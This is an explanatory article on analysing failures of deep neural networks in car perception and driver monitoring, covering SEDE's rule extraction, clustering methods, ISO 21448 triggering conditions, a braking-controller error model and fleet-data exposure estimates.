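The first search produces varied images that belong to the cluster. An image outside the cluster scores better the closer it is to the cluster, and an image inside scores better the more its settings differ from those of its nearest neighbour. Without the second rule, the search might produce only images of people with blue eyes whose heads are turned by 45 degrees, and eye colour would wrongly appear to matter.

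These representative images may or may not make the network fail, so for each one, the second search looks for a similar image that does. Candidates outside the cluster score worst. Candidates closer to a different representative image score better, and candidates that the network gets right score better still, with higher scores for those on which it is less certain. Failures score best, especially if they are very similar to the representative image.

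The third search looks for an image that the network processes correctly and that is as close as possible to each failing one. This image may lie outside the cluster, because some clusters may contain no correctly processed images. Such pairs show where failure begins. For example, if the network fails with the head at 52 degrees and succeeds at 49, with almost everything else unchanged, the limit lies between those angles.

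For the first search, Fahmy and colleagues designed their own algorithm and compared it with two existing ones. Given equal running time, theirs reached 27 of the 31 clusters in their study, while the other two reached 26 and 23.

### From images to a rule

The failing and passing images go to PART, an algorithm that learns a list of if-then rules. PART builds part of a decision tree, makes a rule from the leaf that covers the most images, removes those images and repeats the process with the rest. A rule applies only if no earlier rule does. The table gives the paper's sample list, with angles in degrees. HeadPose_Y describes how far the head turns sideways, and HeadPose_Z how far it tilts towards a shoulder.

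| Rule | Condition | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | HeadPose_Y above 50.34 | Failure |
| 2 | HeadPose_Y below 13.34 | Correct |
| 3 | HeadPose_Z above 60 and HeadPose_Y above 30 | Failure |
| 4 | HeadPose_Z at or below 60 | Correct |
| 5 | Everything else | Failure |

Rule 1 covers heads turned so far that one eye is barely visible. Rule 2 then removes heads that face forward or turn the other way, which leaves values of HeadPose_Y from 13.34 to 50.34. In that range, rule 3 predicts failure for tilted heads turned by more than 30 degrees, and rule 4 predicts a correct result for all heads not tilted beyond 60. Rule 5 predicts failure for the remaining heads, which are tilted beyond 60 and turned by 13.34 to 30 degrees.

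Rules 3 and 5 together therefore cover every tilted head in the middle range, so the limit of 30 degrees makes no difference. The network is predicted to fail in two cases:

- HeadPose_Y is above 50.34.
- HeadPose_Z is above 60 and HeadPose_Y is between 13.34 and 50.34.

This is much easier to read than the expression SEDE produces, which joins each failure rule to the negation of all the rules before it. It is also easier to relate to driving. Drivers rarely tilt their heads sideways by more than 60 degrees, so the first case would probably cover most real failures under this rule.

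PART leaves out any parameter that does not help to separate failures from correct results. In the example, it leaves out HeadPose_X because the person is looking upwards, with HeadPose_X above 10, in all the failing images and also in the passing images next to them. SEDE then adds HeadPose_X above 10 to the rule so that it describes the whole cluster. The final condition is that the head is tilted up by more than 10 degrees and meets one of the two conditions above.

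Less evidence supports the added restriction than the rest of the rule. The failing and passing pairs show that turning the head further affects whether the network fails, but not that the network stops failing when the person looks down, because the search may never have tried such images. Someone with HeadPose_X at 5 and HeadPose_Y at 60 falls outside the rule, but the network may still fail.

For every parameter that PART leaves out, SEDE limits the rule to the range between the lowest and highest values found among the cluster's failing images. Each cluster has at most 25 such images, and 25 values drawn at random span only about 92% of a parameter's range on average. With ten irrelevant parameters that vary evenly and independently, the rule would match less than half of the cases in which the relevant condition holds. Images in a cluster vary less than random ones, so the real loss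 could be larger. An engineer who uses the rule to estimate how often the condition occurs should first remove the limits on parameters that have no plausible effect on the failure, or the estimate will be too low.

### How well the rules predict failure

Fahmy and colleagues tested SEDE on three networks. Two sort head poses into nine classes, such as straight, turned left or reclined, and differ mainly in the simulator that supplied their training images. The third locates 27 points on the face, such as those outlining the mouth, and fails if its average error is four pixels or more.

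HUDD found 31 clusters in the networks' failures on real photographs, and the simulators could reproduce 27 of them. For one of these, the second search found no images that made the network fail, possibly because jewellery caused the real failures and the simulator cannot draw it. That left 26 clusters with a rule. The other five may be no less dangerous, and they may well involve conditions that nobody thought to include in the simulator.

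For each of the 26 rules, the researchers drew 500 simulated images with settings chosen at random within the rule's ranges. They compared the network's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on random simulated images.

| Network | Clusters with a rule | Accuracy on random simulated images | Accuracy inside the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, IEE-Faces | 7 of 10 | 87.0% | 6.2% to 79.8% |
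| Head pose, IEE-Humans | 10 of 11 | 85.2% | 34.0% to 66.6% |
| Facial points, IEE-Faces | 9 of 10 | 43.2% | 2.0% to 39.2% |

For all 26 rules, the network was less accurate on images that matched the rule, and the difference was statistically significant for 25. Among the head-pose rules, the failure rate ranges from about 20% to almost 94%, compared with 13% for random images. The study counts even the rule with the lowest failure rate as a hazard-triggering event, although the network is usually right on images that match it. A risk calculation would therefore need the failure rate under each rule as well as how often the condition occurs.

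The failure rates apply only to the simulator. The test images are spread evenly over each rule's ranges, but real drivers' head positions are not. If a rule covers angles from 50 to 90 degrees, most drivers who meet it may be only slightly above 50, where the network might fail less often. Fahmy and colleagues did not estimate how often drivers meet any of the conditions, although they give that estimate as a main reason for finding the conditions.

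The networks' accuracy also differs greatly between simulated images and photographs. The first head-pose network was right on 87% of random simulated images but 52% of the photographs. Something in the photographs makes it fail more often, and the simulator may not reproduce it. The facial-point network shows the opposite pattern, with 80% accuracy on photographs and 43% on simulated images. Because it fails on most simulated faces anyway, a rule with an accuracy of 30% may reflect the simulator more than drivers.

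The link between the simulated images and the photographs depends on the cluster distance. Fahmy and colleagues showed that SEDE's images lie closer to the centre of each cluster than random failing images do, by an average of 81%, 55% and 25% for the three networks. However, the searches used the same distance to select the images, so this result confirms only that the searches worked, not that the simulated faces share the condition that made the network fail on the photographs. A direct test would apply the rules to new photographs with known head angles and lighting.

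The photographs were limited too. The head-pose images came from a public collection of 20 people turning their heads in front of a motion sensor. Only two of them were close enough to the camera to resemble a driver, so one person's pictures were used for training and the other's for testing. All the head-pose clusters therefore come from failures on a single face. A rule about turned heads may reflect a general weakness, or it may reflect that person's nose, hair or glasses. Keeping the test person out of the training data was sensible, since a car has to recognise drivers it has never seen, but one person cannot represent all drivers.

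### Retraining with the rules

SEDE can also use the rules to generate new training data. For each cluster, it generates 50 simulated images that match that cluster's rule, and the simulator labels them automatically. The researchers combined these with 5% of the original simulated training images and all of the real ones, and trained each network further. They compared the results with those from training on the same number of new images chosen either by HUDD or at random.

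| Network | Original accuracy on photographs | Change with random images | Change with HUDD | Change with SEDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, IEE-Faces | 51.65% | −7.32 points | −5.85 points | +4.50 points |
| Head pose, IEE-Humans | 51.03% | +4.54 points | +9.62 points | +18.65 points |
| Facial points, IEE-Faces | 80.06% | −2.65 points | −0.11 points | +6.07 points |

This is the best evidence that the rules reflect something about the real failures, because the test images here are photographs. If the rules described only quirks of the simulator, training on images that match the rules should not have helped more than training on random ones. The largest gain came with the more realistic simulator, which also fits the view that the rules reflect real failures.

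The size of the gains is less certain. In each run, the researchers retrained the network three times and kept the version with the highest accuracy on the test set, which makes the result look better than it would on new photographs. The same test set apparently also supplied the failures from which SEDE learned its rules, so the new training images were aimed at the same photographs later used to measure the improvement. For the head-pose networks, those photographs again showed only one person.

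These problems affect the comparison with HUDD less, because HUDD had the same three attempts and the same clusters. SEDE beat HUDD by 6 to 10 points, and the results over ten runs hardly overlapped, so SEDE probably chooses better training images when both rely on a simulator. It is unknown whether SEDE would add 18 points for a new driver. Even after retraining, the better head-pose network was wrong on about 30% of the photographs, so other safeguards were still needed.

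The three searches together took 80 hours for the networks that use IEE-Faces and 400 hours for the one that uses IEE-Humans. These figures appear to be per cluster, since the first search alone generates at least 2,500 images, which takes about 14 hours even with the faster simulator. If so, searching all 11 clusters of the second head-pose network one after another would take about six months. Engineers could search the clusters in parallel or stop earlier. For that network, the first search had reached every cluster after 20 of its 200 hours, although the images became more varied with time.

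### Clustering without access to the network

HUDD and SEDE need the activations inside the network, which a carmaker that buys a finished network from a supplier may not have access to. SAFE (Safety Analysis based on Feature Extraction), the method behind the test with doctoral students, needs only the failed images. It passes them through VGG-16, a separate network already trained on a large public collection of everyday images, and records 512 numbers that describe each image's visual features. It compresses these to 256 and then looks for dense groups of similar images.

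Attaoui and colleagues used the list of values at which experts expected failures to compare SAFE with HUDD. SAFE's clusters covered more of these values than HUDD's: 92% against 71% for gaze, 64% against 50% for closed eyes, and 80% against 60% for head pose. SAFE also needed much less time and storage. Its slowest case took three and a half minutes, compared with 65 minutes for HUDD, and its data for the gaze network took up 74 megabytes, compared with about 79 gigabytes.

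SAFE ignores the network under test but explains the network's failures better, perhaps partly because of how the methods were evaluated. The evaluation gives higher scores to clusters in which visible features such as the head angle hardly vary, and SAFE groups images by how they look. If two similar-looking images failed for different reasons inside the network, SAFE would probably put them together without lowering its score. Visual similarity is still useful for finding conditions that an engineer can recognise and count.

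SAFE can also leave out rare conditions, because it treats images in sparse regions as noise. In the head-pose example, a region needed at least nine images to count as dense. Attaoui and colleagues argue that this threshold adapts to the data and will rarely exceed ten. But a dangerous condition may appear only three or four times in a test set, and an engineer who looks only at the clusters would miss it.

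*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) later compared 99 combinations of feature extraction and clustering. The researchers introduced known causes of failure, such as poor lighting or a badly configured camera, so that they could check the clusters against them. In the best combinations, an average of 94.3% of the images in a cluster shared the same cause, and the clusters captured 96.7% of the causes. The results held for causes behind fewer than 10% of the failures. This is stronger evidence than the earlier tests, in which researchers could only judge whether a cluster's common feature was a plausible cause. Failures in real use may be less distinct than the planted ones.

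Engineers still have to name the cause of each cluster, and the researchers left combining this method with SEDE to future work. That may not be simple, because SEDE needs a measure of distance between photographs and simulated images. HUDD's heatmaps provide one that can filter out some irrelevant detail, but a distance based on visual features might mainly reflect the difference between a photograph and a simulated image.

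All of these methods come from one research group and its industrial partner. Fahmy's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Supporting Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Automated Debugging and Repair*, brings them together and reports tests on seven automotive networks defined with IEE. Tests by other groups on road scenes with many objects would show whether the methods work beyond cropped images of faces and signs.

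### Describing failures in words

*CAFD* (2026) uses vision-language models, which connect images with text, to detect faults in DNNs. It counts faults by clustering failed inputs much as SAFE does, using features from VGG-16. The clustering method comes from Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who inspected the clusters by hand and found that inputs in the same cluster failed for the same underlying reason. This supports the idea behind HUDD and SAFE, but people still had to interpret the clusters.

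A language model can take over some of that interpretation. In *VISLIX* (2025), a framework for checking vision models, a GPT model first describes individual errors of an object detector, such as a missed object or a false detection. In response to two further prompts, it gives three keywords that sum up the surroundings and the main reason for a group of errors, then writes a short summary for someone who has not seen the pictures. This takes far less work than building a simulator, and the description can mention anything visible in the image, such as teeth or jewellery, which IEE's simulators could not vary.

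But a keyword such as "low light" has no threshold, so an engineer can't tell which hours of driving to count. The prompts also give the model only the errors. If most of the test images show wet roads, "wet road" may appear as the reason for a group of failures even though the detector works just as well on wet roads as on dry ones. SEDE's third search addresses this problem by finding similar images that the network gets right. An engineer who uses keywords would need a similar check, such as comparing the error rates on wet and dry roads.

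*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) locates the weakness inside the network. It uses CLIP, a vision-language model, to express what a separate image classifier has detected in terms of human concepts. It then attributes each error either to the encoder, which extracts features from the image, or to the head, which turns those features into a class. About 40% of ordinary misclassifications arose in the encoder and 60% in the head. For images deliberately altered to fool the classifier, 90% of the errors arose in the encoder. In the terms of ISO 21448, this analysis helps to identify the functional insufficiency, while SEDE describes the triggering condition. An engineer who knows that a network fails on images of turned heads could use this kind of analysis to decide whether to retrain the whole network or only its final layers.

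## An automatic speed controller: is the triggering event the root cause?

Fahmy and colleagues call hazard-triggering events the root causes of DNN failures, whereas in ISO 21448:2022 a condition only activates an existing weakness. Engineers who see rain as the root cause may keep the car off wet roads, but those who see the network as the cause will try to repair it.

The group's earlier HUDD study could support either answer. Fahmy and colleagues define a root cause as a source of a defect whose removal reduces or eliminates the defect. In their example, a network labels most female doctors as nurses because its training set is severely imbalanced by gender. An engineer might discover the imbalance by noticing that the misclassified doctors have long hair. The imbalance is the root cause, and the long hair is only a clue. As the SEDE study uses the term, however, the long hair would be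 the root cause.

### The condition and the weakness

Suppose that visible teeth do cause the failure of the head-pose network whose training images showed no white teeth. The failure disappears if the driver closes their mouth. It also disappears if engineers successfully retrain the network on smiling faces, even though the driver is still smiling. Both the smile and the network's weakness therefore pass the test in the definition, so we cannot use the test to choose between them.

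Other accounts place the cause further back. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) describes a DNN's insufficiencies as latent weaknesses that become apparent only on particular data, called a triggering event. It traces these weaknesses to "inherited" reasons (the principles of current AI technology) and "acquired" reasons, such as data specification, network design and training. The missing teeth would be an acquired reason. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) gives a similar chain, in which limits in the training data or architecture cause an insufficiency and a triggering condition uncovers it.

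The chain could go back further, to the budget. The head-pose network's training images came from only six face models, because making each model takes expensive manual work. Identifying which link an engineer can do something about is more useful than calling the budget the root cause.

Engineers need to know the triggering condition to estimate how often failures will occur and to restrict the car's use. They can find out how often it rains and switch a function off in heavy rain, but they can't count how often a car encounters a "lack of generalisation". To repair the network, they need to know its weakness and what caused it. A successful repair can stop rain from triggering failures, so a list of triggering conditions made for one version of a network may be wrong for the next.

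Removing a single condition is hard in practice, though SEDE's pairs of similar failing and passing images come close to doing so. Czarnecki and Kuwajima doubt that engineers can do this in general. A detector may miss an object because of its surroundings or because of noise that nobody can describe, and it may be impossible to create an image in which only that factor changes. They argue that identifying triggering conditions, as ISO asks, may be neither feasible nor necessary for assuring safety. Engineers could instead divide driving into groups of conditions, such as types of vehicle and weather, and measure the error rate in each group.

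A correlation between a condition and the detector's errors is enough for estimating risk. An error rate measured in fog is useful even if the wet road that often comes with fog is what confuses the detector, as long as the two occur together as often in use as in the tests. But a correlation is not enough for deciding when to restrict the car's use, because if the wet road causes the errors, switching the function off in fog won't prevent them on wet, clear days. Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept that knowing the causal link can help engineers both fix a weakness and argue that the car is safe.

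### Different gaps behind the failures

HUDD's clusters for the gaze network show why engineers can't work out what to repair from the condition alone. Fahmy and colleagues traced the network's failures to gaps in three places.

| What the images share | Where the gap is | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gaze is close to the border between two directions | Training set | Retrain with more such images |
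| The eye looks at the middle of the field, or is closed | Class definitions, which include neither case | Add an output class |
| The face is in an unlikely position and the pupil is barely visible | Control over the simulator | Improve the simulator |

More images of eyes looking at the middle would not help, because none of the network's possible answers is correct. ISO calls this an insufficiency of specification. The unlikely face positions may reflect a problem with the test more than with the network. If real drivers never hold their heads that way, there is no rate of occurrence to estimate.

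The retraining results are consistent with this explanation. Retraining with images that HUDD selected raised the gaze network's accuracy from 95.95% to 96.23%, which removed only about 7% of its errors. The same procedure removed more than half of the errors of the network that detects closed eyes. The gaze network may have had fewer errors left that were easy to fix, but extra images could not have added its missing classes.

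In the border cases, a gaze at 112 degrees belongs to the class "top centre" and a gaze at 113 degrees to the next class. A network that confuses the two has failed by the study's definition, but it is hard to see how the mistake could hurt anyone.

### A wrong output is not yet a hazard

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) estimates how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of individual perception errors in two public collections of driving recordings, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the paper's thresholds for a critical error. Standard accuracy measures don't distinguish these errors from critical ones, because they penalise a detector as much for missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as for missing a vehicle 10 metres ahead on a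 collision course.

In one recording, a detector missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. According to the calculation, the car never needed to brake harder than a moderate 2.4 m/s². But the recorded car did not depend on this detector, and it slowed as the traffic ahead stopped. A car that relied on the detector might have kept its speed. Kaul and colleagues recommend their measures for sorting errors, but warn that the measures do not replace tests in which the car reacts to what it perceives.

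Such tests show that a much shorter gap in detection can be dangerous. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated highway driving in which the vehicle ahead disappeared from the car's perception for more than 0.4 seconds. The car braked late and collided in 27.3% of the runs. The controller treated the vehicle as newly detected when it reappeared, so the controller was partly responsible for the collisions. The study simulated deliberate attacks, but a network's own missed detections could have the same effect.

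Developers can use these differences in training. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports that a training objective focused on safety-relevant errors reduced a driving model's collision rate by nearly 30%.

### How long the car can go without braking

Czarnecki and Kuwajima's error model STEAM (SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model) adds time to ISO's chain of cause and effect. It replaces the single wrong output with a hazardous error sequence, a series of errors that leads to hazardous behaviour. A hazardous error pattern describes a set of such sequences, for example all those with at least 19 missed detections in 150 frames.

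Their analysis method, MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors), finds these patterns by starting with the vehicle's behaviour and working backwards. Czarnecki and Kuwajima demonstrate it on an automatic speed controller that has to stop behind a stationary vehicle. The car is travelling at 15 m/s, or 54 km/h, and the vehicle is 117.5 metres ahead. The controller aims to stop 5 metres behind it and continually calculates how hard to brake:

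required braking = speed² / (2 × (distance to the vehicle − 5 m))

At the start this gives 15² / (2 × 112.5) = 1 m/s², which is comfortable. If the required braking rises, the car brakes harder, up to its limit of 8 m/s². If the controller classifies the road as clear, the car accelerates at 1 m/s² until it is back at 15 m/s.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima calculate that braking must be interrupted for at least 1.97 seconds to lead to contact. By their equations, the worst moment for an interruption is when the car has slowed to about 2.5 m/s and is 8.2 metres from the vehicle. If the car then fails to detect the vehicle for 1.97 seconds, it speeds up to 4.5 m/s and covers 6.9 metres. Full braking over the remaining 1.3 metres stops the car just as it touches the vehicle.

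Longer interruptions can lead to worse crashes. The table gives the severity classes from S0, the lowest, to S3, the highest.

| Highest possible severity | Impact speed | Total interruption of braking |
|---|---|---|
| No crash | – | Less than 1.97 s |
| S0 | Up to 5.3 m/s | 1.97 to 2.29 s |
| S1 | 5.3 to 7.8 m/s | 2.29 to 2.76 s |
| S2 | 7.8 to 10.3 m/s | 2.76 to 3.57 s |
| S3 | 10.3 to 15 m/s | 3.57 to 7.83 s |

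An extra 1.6 seconds of total interruption time can turn a harmless touch into a crash of the highest severity. But the total gives only an upper limit on severity. In one example, two interruptions of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds lead to an impact at 6 m/s. A single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment has the same result, and a single interruption of 4 seconds, the same total as the two combined, could be far worse.

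Some large errors do no harm in this scenario. If the car brakes only half as hard as it should throughout the approach, it stops less than 2 metres past its target, still well short of the vehicle. According to the formula, a detector would cause this if it estimated the remaining distance to the stopping point at twice its true value. Most engineers would count such an estimate as a DNN failure. However, the car would have to brake late and hard, which could put it at risk from traffic behind.

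### From the brakes back to the network

Czarnecki and Kuwajima then work out which missed detections would interrupt the braking for that long. The model divides time into steps of 0.1 seconds, and the approach lasts at most 150 steps. They round 1.97 seconds down to 19 steps, so the hazardous behaviour is an interruption of braking in at least 19 of the 150 steps.

The controller gets its information from a tracker, conventional software that follows objects from one frame to the next. The controller stops braking exactly when the tracker reports no vehicle, so the tracker must lose the vehicle in at least 19 steps. The tracker gets its detections from the DNN. It can bridge a short run of misses but never loses a vehicle that the DNN detects, so the DNN must miss the vehicle in at least 19 frames. Computer scientists call this a weakest-precondition analysis because the aim is to find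 the broadest set of inputs that produce a given output.

The result for the DNN is deliberately cautious because it includes harmless sequences as well as all dangerous ones. For example, a DNN that misses the vehicle in every second frame misses it in 75 out of 150 frames, but a tracker that can bridge several frames would never lose the vehicle.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the method on real automated driving software in a detailed simulator. The software's lidar detector was a DNN, and its tracker could bridge nine misses. With figures adjusted to this system, the model predicted that up to 16 consecutive misses would be safe. They then removed the vehicle from the detector's output for 23 to 27 consecutive frames, at the worst moment according to the model. They ran each case 100 times. The car never crashed with 23 misses, crashed in 17% of runs with 24, and crashed in every run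 with 27.

The model was too cautious mainly because it assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as possible whenever it lost track of the other vehicle. Czarnecki and Kuwajima treat 23 misses as safe, but 100 runs without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 3%, so the lower figure of 16 is a safer basis for a requirement. The limit also depends on the system and the situation. In a similar case in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash.

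For the system they tested, Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose limiting the probability of 24 or more misses within 56 frames, the time the car normally takes to stop. Burton likewise suggests that requirements for a network should specify how many consecutive errors the system can tolerate. An average error rate can't show whether a network meets such a requirement. If a detector missed one frame in ten and the misses were independent, 24 or more would occur within 56 frames in only about two approaches in ten billion. But a triggering condition, such as an oddly shaped trailer in fog, persists from frame to frame, so one miss makes the next more likely. Triggering conditions are dangerous largely because they cause misses to cluster in this way.

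MoSAFE traces causes back only as far as the DNN, because nobody can work out from the network's parameters which images it will miss. Engineers have to test the network under different conditions, measure how often the hazardous pattern occurs in each, and multiply that rate by how often the car meets the condition. The method also requires that people can interpret the signals between the network and the rest of the system, such as a distance in metres. Czarnecki and Kuwajima say that it does not work for driving systems made up mainly of neural networks, whose parts exchange internal codes that people can't readily interpret. They analysed six scenarios, all about braking, accelerating or giving way, and left steering to future work.

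### When an event counts as hazard-triggering

SEDE's rules describe conditions in which a network often fails on single images. Attaoui and colleagues leave engineers to judge the safety impact of these conditions from their knowledge of the system. STEAM makes that task more specific by setting two criteria. The condition must activate a weakness long enough to cause a sequence of errors that the rest of the system can't tolerate, and the vehicle's resulting behaviour must be able to hurt someone. For a system that only monitors the driver, the sequence must leave it unable to detect or correct the driver's inattention.

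In the gaze example, a driver who glances over their shoulder before changing lanes may have a turned and shadowed face for only a second. If the monitoring system waits several seconds before giving a warning, a failure that short makes no difference. A driver who turns to talk to a passenger may hold the same pose for much longer, and if the network reads the gaze as on the road, the system never gives the warning. The hazard-triggering event therefore has to include a duration as well as the head and light angles. Engineers also have to find out how often drivers hold the pose for that long, which they can't do with still images from a simulator.

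## Fleet data from production cars: how often a condition is met

Engineers have to observe people driving to find out how often drivers' faces are both turned and in shadow. They also have to specify whether they are measuring occurrence or exposure.

### Occurrence and exposure

For the driver-monitoring camera, occurrence is the share of driving time in which the driver's face is turned and in shadow, and exposure is the share in which a wrong path would make the car hit something. Fahmy and colleagues first describe their "probability of exposure" as exposure to a specific hazard, which is close to the ISO meaning, but their example is mainly one of occurrence because it omits what is on the road around the car. Putze and colleagues mention a similar usage in PEGASUS, a German project on testing automated driving, where researchers tried to quantify exposure by estimating how often triggering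 environmental conditions arise. An engineer who enters such a figure as exposure in a risk calculation may count the condition twice and leave out the traffic.

Under ISO 26262, exposure describes the situation a car is in when something breaks. A chip usually fails for reasons unrelated to the traffic, so engineers can often treat the fault and the situation as independent. They can't assume this for a triggering condition, because it is part of the scenario. For example, drivers look over their shoulders before changing lanes, when a vehicle in the next lane matters most. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that, under Clause 6.3 of ISO 21448, engineers who use exposure to argue that a risk is low must account for the statistical dependence between being in the scenario and meeting the triggering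 condition.

### Recordings from Mercedes production cars

Reichenbächer and colleagues, from Mercedes-Benz and the University of Tübingen, want to obtain such probabilities from customers' cars. They assume that observing traffic at a few fixed places cannot represent road traffic as a whole. Some events also happen only in customers' cars, such as a driver unexpectedly taking over from an automated system. They aim to build a knowledge base of the probability of each concrete driving scenario across all road traffic.

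The 2024 paper outlines this project and explains the method, but it contains no estimated frequencies or fitted probability distributions. The data are recordings of the messages that a production car's components exchange over its internal network, plus a high-definition map of the road. The paper illustrates the method with a short stretch of one drive. The recording car follows another vehicle in the right lane. A third vehicle overtakes the recording car on the left, cuts in ahead of it and slows down, then speeds up, returns to the left lane and passes the other vehicle as well.

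Software first describes the drive in words. At every moment, it assigns each vehicle one action along the lane, such as slowing down, and one action across it, such as changing lanes. A pattern search can then find every cut-in in which the vehicle brakes straight after changing lanes. These labels contain no speeds or distances, so they can't show how dangerous a cut-in was. The software therefore also fits an equation to each action, for example a polynomial of the fifth degree:

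P(t) = a₀t⁵ + a₁t⁴ + a₂t³ + a₃t² + a₄t + a₅

Here t is time and P(t) is the vehicle's position along or across the lane. Six numbers can replace the full recording of an action, which helps when storage and wireless bandwidth are limited. A lane change needs two equations because the software measures position from the centre of the current lane, so the value jumps when the vehicle crosses the line. An equation for speed must also give the correct distance driven, because small errors would otherwise add up over a long recording.

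Each curve describes how one vehicle moved during one lane change. To obtain a probability distribution, engineers would have to collect curves from many lane changes and work out how their parameters vary together. Reichenbächer and colleagues call this an open research question. They plan to examine a Bayesian network, which represents a joint probability distribution by linking variables that directly depend on one another. A first experiment could relate the shape of a lane change to the car's speed and the surrounding scenario.

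A copula is another tool for this purpose. It is a function that joins the separate distributions of several variables into one joint distribution. *Modeling Stochastic Data Using Copulas For Application in Validation of Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes how researchers use distributions and dependencies from real driving data to recreate scenarios in simulation.

The Mercedes project focuses on how road users move. It could eventually help estimate how often a vehicle ahead swerves out of its lane, one of the triggering events in the NHTSA study, but not how often a shadow falls on a driver's face. A broader count would also need labels for the surroundings. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes labelling each segment of a fleet's driving logs with one of 21 driving behaviours and with the conditions at the time, such as those that define the ODD. Engineers could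 then see which combinations of behaviour and conditions the fleet has covered, but the paper leaves this application to future work.

### Rates from 63 hours of test drives

Dedicated test drives have already produced rates of occurrence. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) used recordings from a single car with three radars and a camera. Twenty experienced drivers each drove a prescribed 50-kilometre route of urban roads, rural roads and highways six times. Software tagged what the surrounding vehicles were doing and searched for three combinations of tags.

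| Scenario | Number in 63 hours | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead slows down | 1,300 | 20.6 |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 297 | 4.71 |
| The car approaches a slower vehicle | 291 | 4.63 |

The random error in these rates is small. If the cut-ins were independent, a count of 297 would be compatible with a true rate of about 4.2 to 5.3 per hour. But this range covers only chance variation on the same route with similar drivers. A different city or a snowy month could have a rate well outside it, and de Gelder and Op den Camp say their method assumes data collected under the conditions of the system's ODD. The rates also describe traffic scenarios, which may not contain a condition that makes a network fail.

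Rare conditions are harder to count. Something that happens on average once in 100 hours has a slightly better than even chance of never appearing in 63 hours. De Gelder and Op den Camp faced this problem when they estimated how hard the vehicle ahead might brake. They looked for a range of scenarios that drivers would go outside only once in 100 hours. A smoothed distribution fitted to all the data gave an upper limit of 5.41 m/s², while an extreme-value method fitted to the hardest 10% of the decelerations gave 3.36 m/s². The limits are not fully comparable because the first range also restricts speed, but both methods extrapolate beyond the hours recorded, and the result depends heavily on which method is used.

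A rate per hour is also different from a share of driving time. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) allows engineers to state exposure either way, but to convert between the two they need to know how long each event lasts. If a cut-in took five seconds, for example, 4.71 cut-ins per hour would make up about 0.65% of driving time. Recording both figures is safer for a triggering condition, since a few long conversations with a turned head may matter more than hundreds of brief glances.

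### Other sources and their errors

Engineers want the frequency of a condition because it lets them split a difficult measurement into two easier ones. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, describe the calculation, which ISO 21448 includes in an annex:

rate of hazardous behaviour = frequency of the triggering condition × probability of the behaviour under that condition

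Engineers can estimate how often a condition occurs from ordinary driving, and the probability of failure under that condition from targeted tests. If they have 95% confidence in an upper limit for each, they have at least 90% confidence that the rate of failures under that condition is below the product of the two limits. However, every source of frequency data has its own bias, which changes the result by the same proportion.

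Manufacturers' test drives overstate how often difficult conditions occur if planners choose demanding routes to see more failures. Betschinske and colleagues discuss a correction called importance sampling, which gives each observation a weight. Suppose test cars spend 30% of their time in rain and customers spend 10%. Each rainy hour then counts as a third of an hour, and each dry hour as about 1.3 hours. The researchers found no published field test that uses this correction, partly because so many features of a route can affect the system. The correction also requires the customers' 10% as an input, so engineers can't use it to find out how often customers drive in rain.

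Recordings from an earlier car model cost less than new test drives. But Betschinske and colleagues point out that there is no established method for adjusting figures that depend on the older system, and that even a small software change can greatly alter how a system behaves. The frequency of rain should carry over from one model to the next if customers drive both in the same places, but the frequency of the object detector's false alarms may change.

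Traffic statistics mostly count crashes. Dividing the total distance driven by the number of rear-end collisions gives the average distance between collisions, and Betschinske and colleagues consider such statistics generally reliable as a benchmark for acceptable risk. But the figure leaves out the times drivers met the same conditions without crashing, so it is little help in estimating how often those conditions occur. Weather records can supply the share of hours with rain at one place, but people don't drive equally at all hours, and many stay at home in heavy snow, so engineers would have to weight the records by when and where people drive. Even then, a rain gauge doesn't measure the spray behind a truck, which can last after the rain has stopped.

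Experts can fill some of these gaps. Fahmy and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the field to estimate how often their conditions arise, but don't say how. ISO 21448 allows expert knowledge of similar systems to justify less test driving. In Bayesian statistics, engineers can express such knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution that they update with each new observation. Betschinske and colleagues warn that no standard method exists for turning expert opinion into a prior, and that the choice of prior can strongly affect the result. Until such a method exists, they recommend a prior that favours no value over another, which makes no use of the experts' knowledge.

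Experts are more useful for identifying difficult conditions than for estimating how often they occur. *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Zhu, 2025), a doctoral thesis written in collaboration with Volkswagen, uses expert workshops to identify such conditions. It also reconstructs scenarios from disengagements, the moments in test drives when the automated system hands over control or the driver takes over. A list of disengagements contains the cases that went badly, so to estimate how often the conditions occur, engineers would also need to know how often the car met them and handled them successfully.

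### The exposure classes of ISO 26262

Car manufacturers already have a scale for estimating how often a condition is met. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes five exposure classes, from E0 for "almost never" to E4 for "very frequently". *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists the upper four by name. An annex to Part 3 of ISO 26262 gives shares of average operating time for three of those four.

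| Class | Probability of exposure | Share of operating time |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Almost never | No figure |
| E1 | Very low | No figure |
| E2 | Low | Below 1% |
| E3 | Medium | 1% to 10% |
| E4 | High | Above 10% |

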